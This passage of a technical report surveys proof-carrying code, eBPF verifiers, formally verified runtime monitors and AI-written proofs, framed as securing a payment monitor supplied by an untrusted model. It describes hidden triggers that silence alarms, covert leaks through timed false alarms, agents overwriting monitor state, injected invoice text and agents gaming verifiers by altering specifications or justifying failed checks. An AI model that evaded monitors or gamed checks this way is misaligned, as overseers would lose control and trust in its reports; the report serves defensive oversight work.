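Their policy let a filter read the packet and write only to a 16-byte scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, which guaranteed that every filter would finish. The researchers wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

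| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 ms |

The researchers timed these filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network and compared them with three other ways of keeping the kernel safe. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interpreted each filter one instruction at a time and checked it as it ran, which made it about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted around their memory operations. They were also faster than filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3, whose compiler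 adds its own checks.

Checking the proof delays the start, so a proof-carrying filter takes time to catch up. The proof-carrying TCP filter overtook the interpreted version after 1,200 packets, the Modula-3 version after 10,500 and the version with inserted checks after 28,000. That network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so the slowest of these catch-ups took about 28 seconds. The version with inserted checks also followed a looser rule, which let the filter read beyond the end of the packet.

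Producing a proof was slower but manageable, taking 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help. When it got stuck, someone usually had to add a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. An untrusted producer must not be able to add such facts to the host's rules, since one false fact could let it prove any program safe.

### Loops

A loop makes the proof harder because the generator cannot work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. The producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every repetition.

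Suppose a monitor reads a log of $n$ entries, numbered from 0, and uses $i$ to count the entries it has read. The invariant is $0 \le i \le n$. It holds at the start, when $i = 0$. If the monitor reads entry $i$ only when $i < n$, the read stays inside the log, and adding 1 to $i$ afterward keeps it at or below $n$. One short proof therefore covers a log of any length. If the producer supplies a false invariant, the proof fails.

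Necula and Lee tested the method on one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network data. The routine was twice as fast as the operating system's standard version, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. They had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automating the method. They also warned that proofs could grow exponentially with the length of a program, although this did not happen in their examples. Extra invariants can help by dividing a long proof into shorter ones.

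An invariant like this doesn't show that the loop ever stops. A program that runs forever but accesses only its permitted memory satisfies the policy, so a host that needs the program to finish has to require that separately.

### Shrinking the trusted base

The host has to trust the generator as well as the proof checker. If the generator did not add a requirement for store instructions, a program could write anywhere in memory and still come with a valid proof.

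Some policies also contain special rules that the host takes on trust. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to hand-written functions that extend programs in the language ML. The policy included rules about how ML arranges data in memory, such as the rule that a non-empty list is the address of a pair holding the first item and the rest of the list. Necula proved that his rules and generator were sound, but the host still relied on that proof being correct and on the generator's code matching it.

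Around 2000, Andrew Appel and Amy Felty developed foundational proof-carrying code to remove these parts from the trusted base. They described each machine instruction in ordinary logic, as a relation between the machine's state before and after it runs. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a permitted next step. The producer has to prove this about the actual machine code, starting from the description of the machine and a few basic axioms of logic and arithmetic.

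Rules about lists then become theorems that the producer has to prove. The producer can still use a generator to organise the work, but a mistake in the generator can only make the proof fail. The host still has to trust the proof checker, the description of the processor and the policy. The main drawback is that the proofs become much harder to build.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

Linux has a modern version of the same problem. Its eBPF system, which grew out of the BSD Packet Filter, lets users load small programs into the kernel to filter network traffic, trace what the system is doing or watch for security threats. A verifier built into the kernel examines each program and tries to determine whether it is safe, so users don't have to supply a proof.

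This verifier has become large and complicated, and all of it belongs to the trusted base. Sun and Su report in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that its complexity and frequent updates keep introducing soundness bugs, which have caused security problems. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because it has limited time and tracks values only approximately.

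*eBPF Certificate Framework* (Sun and Su, 2025) describes how the kernel can use a proof from outside when its own analysis cannot proceed. The kernel works out a logical condition that would allow the analysis to continue and sends it to a program outside the kernel. That program uses a powerful solver to find a proof of the condition, and the kernel checks the proof before resuming the analysis. The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000.

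*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, gives an example. A program performs a calculation whose result can only be 0 or −134. A later instruction would be unsafe, but the program reaches it only if the result is −136. The verifier's approximations include −136 as a possible result, so it would normally reject the program. With the proposed system, a solver produces a 715-step proof that the program can never reach the instruction. The kernel checks the steps and accepts the program.

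Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and it enabled the kernel to accept 403 of them (79%). The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took under three seconds to check. Sun explained on the developers' mailing list that the 512 came from a collection of 1,588 files, after removing files that the verifier analysed in the same way as others. A maintainer had looked at many of the failures and found a lot of them similar, so the acceptance rate may be different for other programs.

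With this design, the kernel rejects fewer safe programs, but the trusted base doesn't shrink. The existing verifier still does most of the analysis, and the kernel has to trust the new checker as well.

Other designs replace the verifier's search. Nelson and Wang (2021) proposed one in which a proof checker validates every result, so bugs in the search cannot let unsafe programs through. In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the developer adds notes about what should be true at various points in a C program. A tool outside the kernel uses the notes to find proofs, and a compiler translates the program, notes and proofs together. The kernel checks only the final result, so it doesn't have to trust the compiler.

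Wu and colleagues tested VEP on 31 safe programs. VEP accepted all of them, while the Linux verifier accepted 18 and PREVAIL, another automatic verifier, accepted 19. VEP required developers to write about one line of notes for every five lines of code. All three systems rejected ten unsafe programs, but VEP's rejections came from the tool outside the kernel. A dishonest producer could skip that tool and send its own code and proofs straight to the kernel, so those ten rejections did not test the kernel's checker.

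Proofs at this level are long even for simple facts. VEP's solver needed 138 lines to prove that adding 1 to a whole number from 0 to 99 gives at most 100. Nobody has to read these lines. The kernel's checker took only a few milliseconds per program on average, although the Linux verifier was usually faster.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a newer prototype with a checker limited to a fixed set of rules about eBPF programs. The producer supplies the loop invariants, so the kernel doesn't have to step through each loop repeatedly. Early results look best for large programs, but the prototype handles only part of eBPF. Defining the safety policy is also a research problem, because the policy has to cover every instruction and kernel function a program can use and be updated as the kernel changes.

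### Checking a translation

Sometimes the verifier already trusts one version of a program and needs to check another. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced translation validation for this purpose in 1998. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) explains that the method checks each output of an untrusted generator instead of the generator itself. For a compiler, a validator compares the source code with the machine code after each compilation and tries to prove that they behave the same.

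Suppose the payment monitor's source code raises an alarm when a payment is over 1,000 and the latest approval is more than $24 \times 60$ minutes old. If the compiled program tests for an age above 1,440, it always agrees with the source. If it tests for 1,440 or above, they disagree when the approval is exactly 24 hours old, and the validator should reject the translation. As with proof-carrying code, the validator may fail to prove that a correct translation is correct, and it then has to reject that translation too.

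A company could use the same idea to get a faster monitor from an untrusted model. It would write a slow, simple monitor that its staff understand, ask the model for a faster version, and accept that version only with a proof that both raise the same alarms on every log. If the simple monitor contains a mistake, the faster one will have it too.

### A harmless monitor can still be useless

A safety policy can include a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true when the program finishes. In the packet-filter experiment the postcondition was simply "true", so the policy did not restrict which packets the filter accepted. A filter that rejected every packet or looked for the wrong port would have passed. Wu and colleagues similarly note that their checker ensures code is safe to run, and that users have to supply further proofs to show that it does what they intended.

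A policy for the payment monitor might allow it only to read the log, write to its own scratch memory and raise alarms. A proof would then show that the monitor can never alter the log, even on an input that sets off a hidden trigger. But the trigger could still stop it from raising an alarm about an unapproved payment of 4,000. The monitor could also leak information through its only output, for example by timing false alarms to spell out an account number, because the policy doesn't limit when it can raise them.

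Necula and Lee's method allows stronger postconditions, and they suggest requiring, for example, that a program release any lock it has taken on shared data before it returns. The company could use the payment rule as the postcondition. A monitor that never raised an alarm would then fail the check, because its producer could not prove that it raises the alarms the rule requires.

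## What can be proved about a monitor or a tripwire?

A proof that the payment monitor satisfies the payment rule on every log would settle the company's hardest question. But there are rules that no monitor can enforce, so the company should check whether its rule is one of them before asking a producer for a proof.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can stop an agent just before a forbidden step. His monitors observe a running system step by step and can only halt it. They have no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

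A monitor of this kind observes one run at a time, so it must be possible to tell from a single run whether the system broke the rule. The violation must occur after a finite number of steps, and later steps must not be able to put it right. A rule like this is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some bad event. If $P$ is the set of runs that obey the rule and $\sigma_{<i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, then

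$$\sigma \notin P \implies \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_{<i}\,\tau \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \tau.$$

A tripwire on the password file enforces a safety property, because the bad event is opening the file. The payment rule is also a safety property, because once the agent has paid out 2,500 without a recent approval, no later approval can undo the violation.

A monitor cannot tell from the one run it observes whether the agent has followed a rule against revealing the passwords in its messages, because that depends on what the agent would have sent if the passwords had been different. The company could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as one of Schneider's examples, in which a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor then only has to remember whether the program has read a file, but it will also block harmless messages.

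A rule that the agent must eventually pay every supplier isn't a safety property either. However long a supplier has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so at no point has it definitely broken the rule.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker proved that monitors that can hold back or insert steps, as well as halt the agent, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must have an invoice on file, but the invoice may arrive after the payment. A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce this rule, because a missing invoice might still arrive. A monitor that can hold back steps can delay each payment until its invoice arrives. If the invoice never arrives, the payment never goes out, so the agent hasn't broken the rule.

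Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the system. Schneider gives the example of a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. Halting the system doesn't stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore separate the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

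- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must answer every request within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the rule about logins by blocking them until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the rule about requests, because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor cannot block a clock tick. It can still raise an alarm when the deadline passes.

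The payment rule resembles the login rule. The agent breaks it by making a payment, and the company can let the monitor block payments. If the company also required the agent to pay every approved invoice within 24 hours, the monitor could report a late payment but couldn't prevent one. Basin and colleagues show that, for rules a finite automaton can express, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor.

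Schneider also points out that several halting monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once. The company could therefore run an untrusted producer's monitor alongside a simple one of its own. If the two are properly isolated, a hidden trigger in the producer's monitor cannot disable the company's.

### The payment rule in temporal logic

Many monitors accept rules written in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Let $P$ mean "this log entry is a payment over 1,000" and $A$ mean "this log entry is an approval". The symbol $\blacklozenge_{[0,1440]}$ means "at this entry or an earlier one, at most 1,440 minutes ago". The payment rule requires that, at every entry,

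$$P \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,1440]}\, A.$$

A monitor for this rule only has to store the time of the latest approval. Here is how it works on the log from the start of the report, with times counted in minutes from midnight on Monday.

| Entry | Minute | Event | Latest approval | Age of approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | Approval | 540 | 0 | Silence |
| 1 | 900 | Payment of 4,000 | 540 | 360 | Silence |
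| 2 | 1,950 | Payment of 900 | 540 | Irrelevant | Silence |
| 3 | 2,040 | Payment of 2,500 | 540 | 1,500 | Alarm |

A short proof shows that this method works on every log whose entries are in time order. Let $L$ be the time the monitor has stored and $t$ the time of a large payment. The monitor updates $L$ at every approval, so $L$ is always the time of the latest approval so far. If $t - L \le 1440$, that approval is recent enough, so silence is correct. If $t - L > 1440$, the latest approval is too old and all the others are at least as old, so an alarm is correct. If there has been no approval, the monitor raises an alarm for every large payment.

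The proof fails if the log entries are out of order, as they would be with the approval dated a year ahead described earlier. Anyone who tries to write the proof will discover this requirement, and the company can then make the system reject out-of-order entries.

The temporal formula also differs slightly from the original. Suppose the log lists a payment at 15:00 and then an approval, also at 15:00. The original formula accepts this because it compares only the times, but the temporal formula rejects it because the approval comes later in the log. The company has to decide which formula it wants.

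Small changes to a rule can make its monitor more complicated. If an approval had to be at least an hour old, to give staff time to withdraw it, the latest approval might be too new while an older one was still valid. The monitor would have to remember every approval from the past hour as well as the latest one from before that. Rules can also combine several time windows, and efficient algorithms for checking such rules are complex enough that errors can go unnoticed.

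Researchers have proposed a similar rule for detecting a real backdoor. In 2024 a developer discovered malicious code in xz, a compression library used in many Linux systems. The code let the holder of a secret key in through the remote login service. The attacker had hidden it in a binary file, so analysing the source code would not have revealed it. Random tests were unlikely to find it because it responded only to the attacker's key. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (2025) starts from the rule that a login process may be treated as authenticated only if the authentication step has already happened. A monitor only has to recognise the backdoor's effect, so nobody needs to find the trigger in advance. But writing the right rule is difficult even here, and the paper refines this one because of a "grave flaw".

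### Certificates for alarms and silence

If the password tripwire raises an alarm, it can identify the log entry that shows the agent opening the file, and anyone can check that entry. If it raises no alarm, this implies that no entry shows the agent opening the file, and someone would have to search the whole log to confirm that.

Under the payment rule, silence about a single large payment is easier to justify than an alarm, as explained earlier. Silence about a whole month is harder to justify because every large payment that month must have a recent approval.

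*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) presents Explanator2, a monitor that produces a certificate for every verdict. Each certificate is a proof that uses a fixed set of rules. For example, a proof of an "if–then" statement at a given entry shows either that the "if" part is false or that the "then" part is true. A proof that an event happened within a time window identifies an entry where it happened, while a proof that it didn't happen has to cover every entry in the window.

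For the four entries in the payment log, the certificates are:

| Entry | Verdict | Certificate | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | $P$ is false at entry 0 | Entry 0 isn't a large payment |
| 1 | Silence | $A$ is true at entry 0 | Entry 0 is an approval, it comes before entry 1, and $900 - 540 = 360$ is at most 1,440 |
| 2 | Silence | $P$ is false at entry 2 | The payment is under the limit |
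| 3 | Alarm | $P$ is true at entry 3, and $A$ is false at entries 1, 2 and 3 | Entry 3 is a large payment, the window starts at minute $2040 - 1440 = 600$, and none of the three entries since then is an approval |

Suppose a hidden trigger makes the monitor stay silent at entry 3. Its certificate for that silence must either state that $P$ is false or cite the approval at entry 0. The checker would reject the first because the entry records a payment of 2,500, and the second because the approval is 1,500 minutes old. The monitor also could not justify a false alarm at entry 1 by leaving the approval out of its certificate, because the checker independently computes which entries the window covers.

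Lima and colleagues proved in Isabelle that a verdict has a valid certificate exactly when it is correct. They also used Isabelle to generate a checker and prove it correct. They believe it was the first verified checker for the output of a monitor that runs alongside a live system. The checker has 6,900 lines, compared with about 4,000 for the monitor, partly because it also tests whether each certificate is as short as possible. In their experiments, Explanator2 was about as fast as most ordinary monitors for rules that refer only to the past, such as the payment rule, but turning on the checker slows it down. The certificates can be very large, and some contain the whole log.

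Explanator2 can't express rules that link particular people or files. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) describes a successor, WhyMon, that can. One of the paper's examples resembles the payment rule. It lets an author publish a file only if the author's manager approved it within the past seven days. In the sample log, Charlie publishes file 152 on day 10, but the only approval for it dates from day 0. To certify the violation, WhyMon must show that no possible manager approved the file in time. There are infinitely many possible names, but one proof can cover all those that never appear in the log, because they behave in the same way.

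WhyMon has about 4,500 lines of unverified code and a verified checker of 1,700 lines. Lima and colleagues ran it on a log of about five million entries from a Nokia project that collected data from mobile phones. They checked the rule that any data deleted from one database must disappear from another within a minute. WhyMon found two violations in just under 18 minutes. MonPoly, a fast monitor that gives no proofs, took 70 seconds. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* records that the checker has also supported rules with regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence of events, since February 2025.

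Certificates help most when a rule has several nested conditions and the verifier doesn't trust whoever wrote the monitor.

### Monitors proved correct for every log

Another approach is to prove the monitor itself correct, once, for a whole language of rules. Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), did this for VeriMon, a simplified version of MonPoly. They proved that, for every log whose entries are in time order and every rule in a large part of the logic, each verdict is correct and VeriMon eventually reports every violation that can be detected from the log. Reports can be delayed when a rule refers to future events. For example, if every payment needed a receipt within two days, VeriMon might have to wait two days before it could report a missing one.

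The proof took about 3,000 lines in Isabelle, which then generated a working program. The program still relies on unverified code from MonPoly to read the rule and the log, and on about 130 lines that connect the parts. If the MonPoly code read "2,500" as 2.5, VeriMon would correctly apply the rule to the wrong number. On one fairly complex rule, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly processed 23,000, though either would be fast enough for a company that makes one payment a minute.

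The researchers also used VeriMon to look for errors in two unverified monitors. They generated thousands of random rules, ran the monitors on four random logs for each rule, and compared the results. They found two errors in MonPoly. One made it report a violation at an entry beyond the end of the log. The other came from a heavily optimised part of the code and affected rules in which the same condition appeared twice with its variables in a different order.

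They also found three inconsistencies in DejaVu, a monitor by another team, all in rules that use equations. In one case, the rule in effect required an event with the value 24, but DejaVu reported no violation on a log without that event. These were accidental errors in tools written by specialists. Random comparison would be much less likely to expose a deliberately hidden trigger, so it would be safer to use the verified monitor itself when the producer is untrusted.

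With a verified monitor, the company only needs someone to write the rule, which is one line long in this case. It doesn't need a strong model to write monitoring code. VeriMon+, the version described in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, also supports sums, averages and comparisons between terms, so the rule can include the limit of 1,000 directly instead of relying on other code to label large payments. The rule could also limit the total paid in a day, to catch an agent that makes many payments of 900, but the company would still have to think of adding that limit.

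### Monitors for physical systems

In a physical system, an alarm at the moment of the violation may be too late. For example, a car can be too close to a wall to stop in time, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts with a mathematical model of the system and a proof that the model is safe. It then derives a monitor that checks whether the real system behaves like the model, so that the proof also applies to the real system.

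Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$, can brake at a rate $b$, and makes a new decision every $\varepsilon$ seconds. If it accelerates at a rate $a$ until the next decision and then brakes, it needs a clear distance of at least

$$v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}a\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + a\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $20 + 1 + 48.4 = 69.4$ metres. If the car has less room than that, the monitor rejects the decision to accelerate and a simpler controller can apply the brakes. The monitor can also compare the measured motion with the model. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, and the monitor would report that the motion no longer fits the model. By then the car might not have enough room to stop, so the model has to allow for bad conditions from the start.

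Joshua Schneider and colleagues note that later work extended ModelPlex into a verified chain of tools ending in a verified compiler. They add that its logic can't easily express rules with time windows, such as the payment rule.

### Guards for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google that combines a formal proof with several steps carried out by language models:

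1. A user describes a safety rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a policy function, which decides whether to allow an action, and a list of constraints that the function must satisfy.
3. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.
4. The system generates tests, and the model corrects the function until it passes them.
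5. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If it fails, the model uses the error message to try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. While the agent is running, the function checks each action before it happens.

If Nagini succeeds, the company knows that the function satisfies its constraints for every permitted input, so a hidden trigger that broke a constraint would fail verification. But the language model also wrote the constraints, and they may be too weak. If the only constraint is that the function returns "allow" or "deny", a function that allows everything will satisfy it.

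The proof also doesn't cover whether the function receives the right values while the agent is running. In the experiments, a language model extracts these values from the agent's data, because the data may be unstructured. Suppose an invoice for 2,500 contains text designed to confuse the model, and the model extracts 250 instead. The proved function will then correctly allow a payment of 250, and the agent will pay 2,500. For payments, the company can avoid this problem by using ordinary code to take the amount directly from the payment instruction. This is harder when a rule depends on the meaning of an email.

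VeriGuard can respond to a violation by ending the task, blocking only that action, withholding the action's result so that the agent has to reconsider, or telling the agent which rule it broke and asking for a new plan. Telling an untrusted agent which rule it broke also reveals something about what the monitor can detect.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which users write rules, and does not involve proofs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have a language model examine the situation and decide what to do next.

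In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios, while adding only milliseconds of delay. These results depend on the conditions that people wrote for the tests. A condition such as "this command is destructive" is itself code, and nobody has proved that it detects every destructive command.

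Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. In the household tasks, 95.56% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better. However, these tests measure a model that is trying to write good rules, and a dishonest model could leave out the rule it intended to break.

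An untrusted model can safely write the policy function, since Nagini checks the result, and suggest rules for a person to read. The company should be much more careful about letting it write the constraints unchecked or supply the inputs while the agent is running, because the proof doesn't cover either.

### Conditions outside the proof

A proof about a monitor applies only to the events the monitor receives. Fred Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. Similarly, a proof about a monitor that reads the log doesn't cover payments that leave no entry there. The company can look for these by comparing the log with the bank's statements, which the agent cannot edit.

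The agent must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. The payment monitor stores a single number, the time of the latest approval. An agent that could overwrite this number with the current time could make unapproved payments for the next 24 hours, even though the monitor would still be running the code that someone had proved correct.

A monitor that isn't running looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, as with Anthropic's classifier. If the monitor must produce a certificate for every entry, even when it finds no violation, a missing certificate shows that something has failed. Planting a violation every day would reveal the same failure.

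Finally, an alarm has to reach someone who will act on it. No monitor can make an accountant respond within ten minutes, which is another reason to hold large payments until a checker has accepted their certificates. If the monitor crashes, the network loses a message or the accountant is asleep, the money stays where it is. Holding payments will delay some legitimate ones, so the company will want a person to be able to release them by hand, using a login that the agent cannot access.

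## Can AI systems supply the proofs?

Proofs protect the company only if somebody can write them, and until recently that took specialists many years. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that all of its C code meets a formal specification, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes how they later added proofs of confidentiality and integrity. The developers reported in 2009 that the original proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it, and covered about 8,700 lines of C, or about two lines per person per working day.

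*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare because handwritten proofs are expensive. Its example is CompCert, a verified C compiler that has been in development for about 20 years. Unverified code has become far cheaper. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from February 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The essay said AI could not yet prove that compiler correct.

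### The price of a proof in 2026

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that using AI agents to prove everything in seL4's development history would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. The estimate multiplies 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by $12.60, which is one agent's average cost per benchmark problem. It assumes that seL4's goals are about as hard as those problems.

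Two researchers have since used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the agents ran for 2,153 hours in total and received 6,058 prompts, which suggests the researchers gave them plenty of direction. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented cloud machines. The agents processed 174 billion tokens of input, which would probably have cost much more without a flat-rate subscription.

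### From passing tests to supplying proofs

Researchers measure proof-writing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A task may require a model to write a specification, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, or all three. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The best result was 97.51% for writing programs, 13.82% for writing proofs, and 6.76% for all three parts together.

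One problem shows why proofs are harder. The program reverses a number's digits by repeatedly moving the last digit of one number to the end of another.

| Step | Digits left | Reversed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

A test only has to compare the last row with the expected answer. A proof for every input needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true of every row. Here, the invariant is that moving the remaining digits across will produce the expected answer. The program doesn't state this, so the model has to work it out.

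Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant in about two minutes and wrote a proof of about 150 lines. For *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had translated all 1,007 problems in the benchmark into 1,325 Lean theorems. Opus 5.5 proved all of the theorems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, the most expensive cost $5.67, and the whole run cost $1,792. The agents could not change the programs or the theorems, and the researchers rechecked every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

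Models improved less than the rise from 14% to 100% suggests. The earlier models had one attempt each and no feedback, while Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean as often as it liked in between. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave it the original task, without feedback, for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. The known proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

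Cheaper models can prove most of the theorems. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of them and Opus 5.5 proved the 179 that Luna could not, at a total recorded cost of $643. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on every attempt, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort.

The company therefore doesn't have to get its proof from the model that wrote the monitor. It can give the code to a cheaper model or one it trusts more, then use the proof checker to test whether the proof is valid. The payment rule is about as short as many of these tasks, so a proof would probably cost a few dollars. If the producer said it couldn't prove such a short program correct, the company would have reason to look more closely.

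### Tasks with faulty specifications

Some failures on these benchmarks come from mistakes in the benchmarks. *VERINA* (2025) introduced 189 short, self-contained tasks in Lean. In an early evaluation, 25.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). By May 2026, a system called Aleph had scored 100%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) says the benchmark's creators confirmed this result.

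Another system, Aristotle, scored 96.8% when it had to prove or disprove that the benchmark's own programs met their specifications. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that it proved 160 of them correct and 23 incorrect. One of the 23 incorrect programs lists the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification required tied numbers to be in order of first appearance, which the program didn't guarantee. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, for example, both 4 and 1 appear twice, so 4 should come before 1. Anyone can check this counterexample by hand, so a failed attempt at a proof can still be useful.

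CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, had more serious problems. Models have to write a specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, and then write a program and prove it correct. The original evaluation had one success. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports runs of three newer agents and errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

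Under CLEVER's scoring, the best agent succeeded on 59 tasks. When Sosso and colleagues let agents prove programs against specifications the agents had written themselves, the best one succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. This count depends on the agents' judgement that those specifications were reasonable readings of the English. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification.

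### Why larger projects are harder

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models plan each program and its proof together, and tested this method on three sets of tasks. One set, AlgoVeri, contains classical algorithms. Another, Lean4Commit0, contains tasks from real software libraries, where several functions have to work together. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Verina | AlgoVeri | Lean4Commit0 |
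|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 44.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 40.3% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 22.2% |

Scores depended much more on the task than on the model. These models also scored well below Aleph and Aristotle on Verina, partly because they had to write the program as well as the proof, and the program had to follow instructions about its method or speed.

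*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. An average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete such a project about twice in 10,000 tries, so its failures must have been concentrated in a few difficult projects.

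Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications in a project often depend on the same few missing invariants. Successful agents built and reused a library of smaller theorems. In the other runs, agents satisfied 83.9% of the specifications that needed no such theorem, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of at least four. Each run lasted 90 minutes, and newer models have come out since, so these figures are probably out of date.

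In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents also rewrote parts of 17 real software projects and proved that 92 of the new versions behave exactly like the old ones. All 92 ran faster in small speed tests. Agents could use the same method to produce the faster monitor described earlier.

These success rates mostly measure how often a producer satisfies the checker when it tries to. As with the Self-Proving models, the failures do little harm to safety.

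### Agents that get around the check

Agents that cannot find a proof sometimes try to pass without one. In Vero, the graders rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. AdaCore, which makes tools for the verifiable language SPARK, published an account of an agent that wrote good code but could prove very little about it. The agent then added notes in the code to justify the failed checks.

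*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to satisfy a verifier, so it had to prevent them from cheating. A complete proof earned between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial proof earned between 0 and 1. A model that altered the specification scored below zero, and one that assumed what it should have proved scored −2 or less. Training raised the success rate on unseen programs in the language Dafny from 66.1% to 93.5%. The penalties work only for forms of cheating that the researchers' audit can detect.

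Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, ran into the same problem on a larger scale. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes how agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, including encryption routines and a messaging program. Automatic provers confirmed almost all of its 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that must be true for the code to pass, and an agent proved the rest in Isabelle.

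A person directed the agents and reviewed the specifications but wrote none of their code or proofs. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates that agents reduced the supervision needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but says this single comparison is only illustrative.

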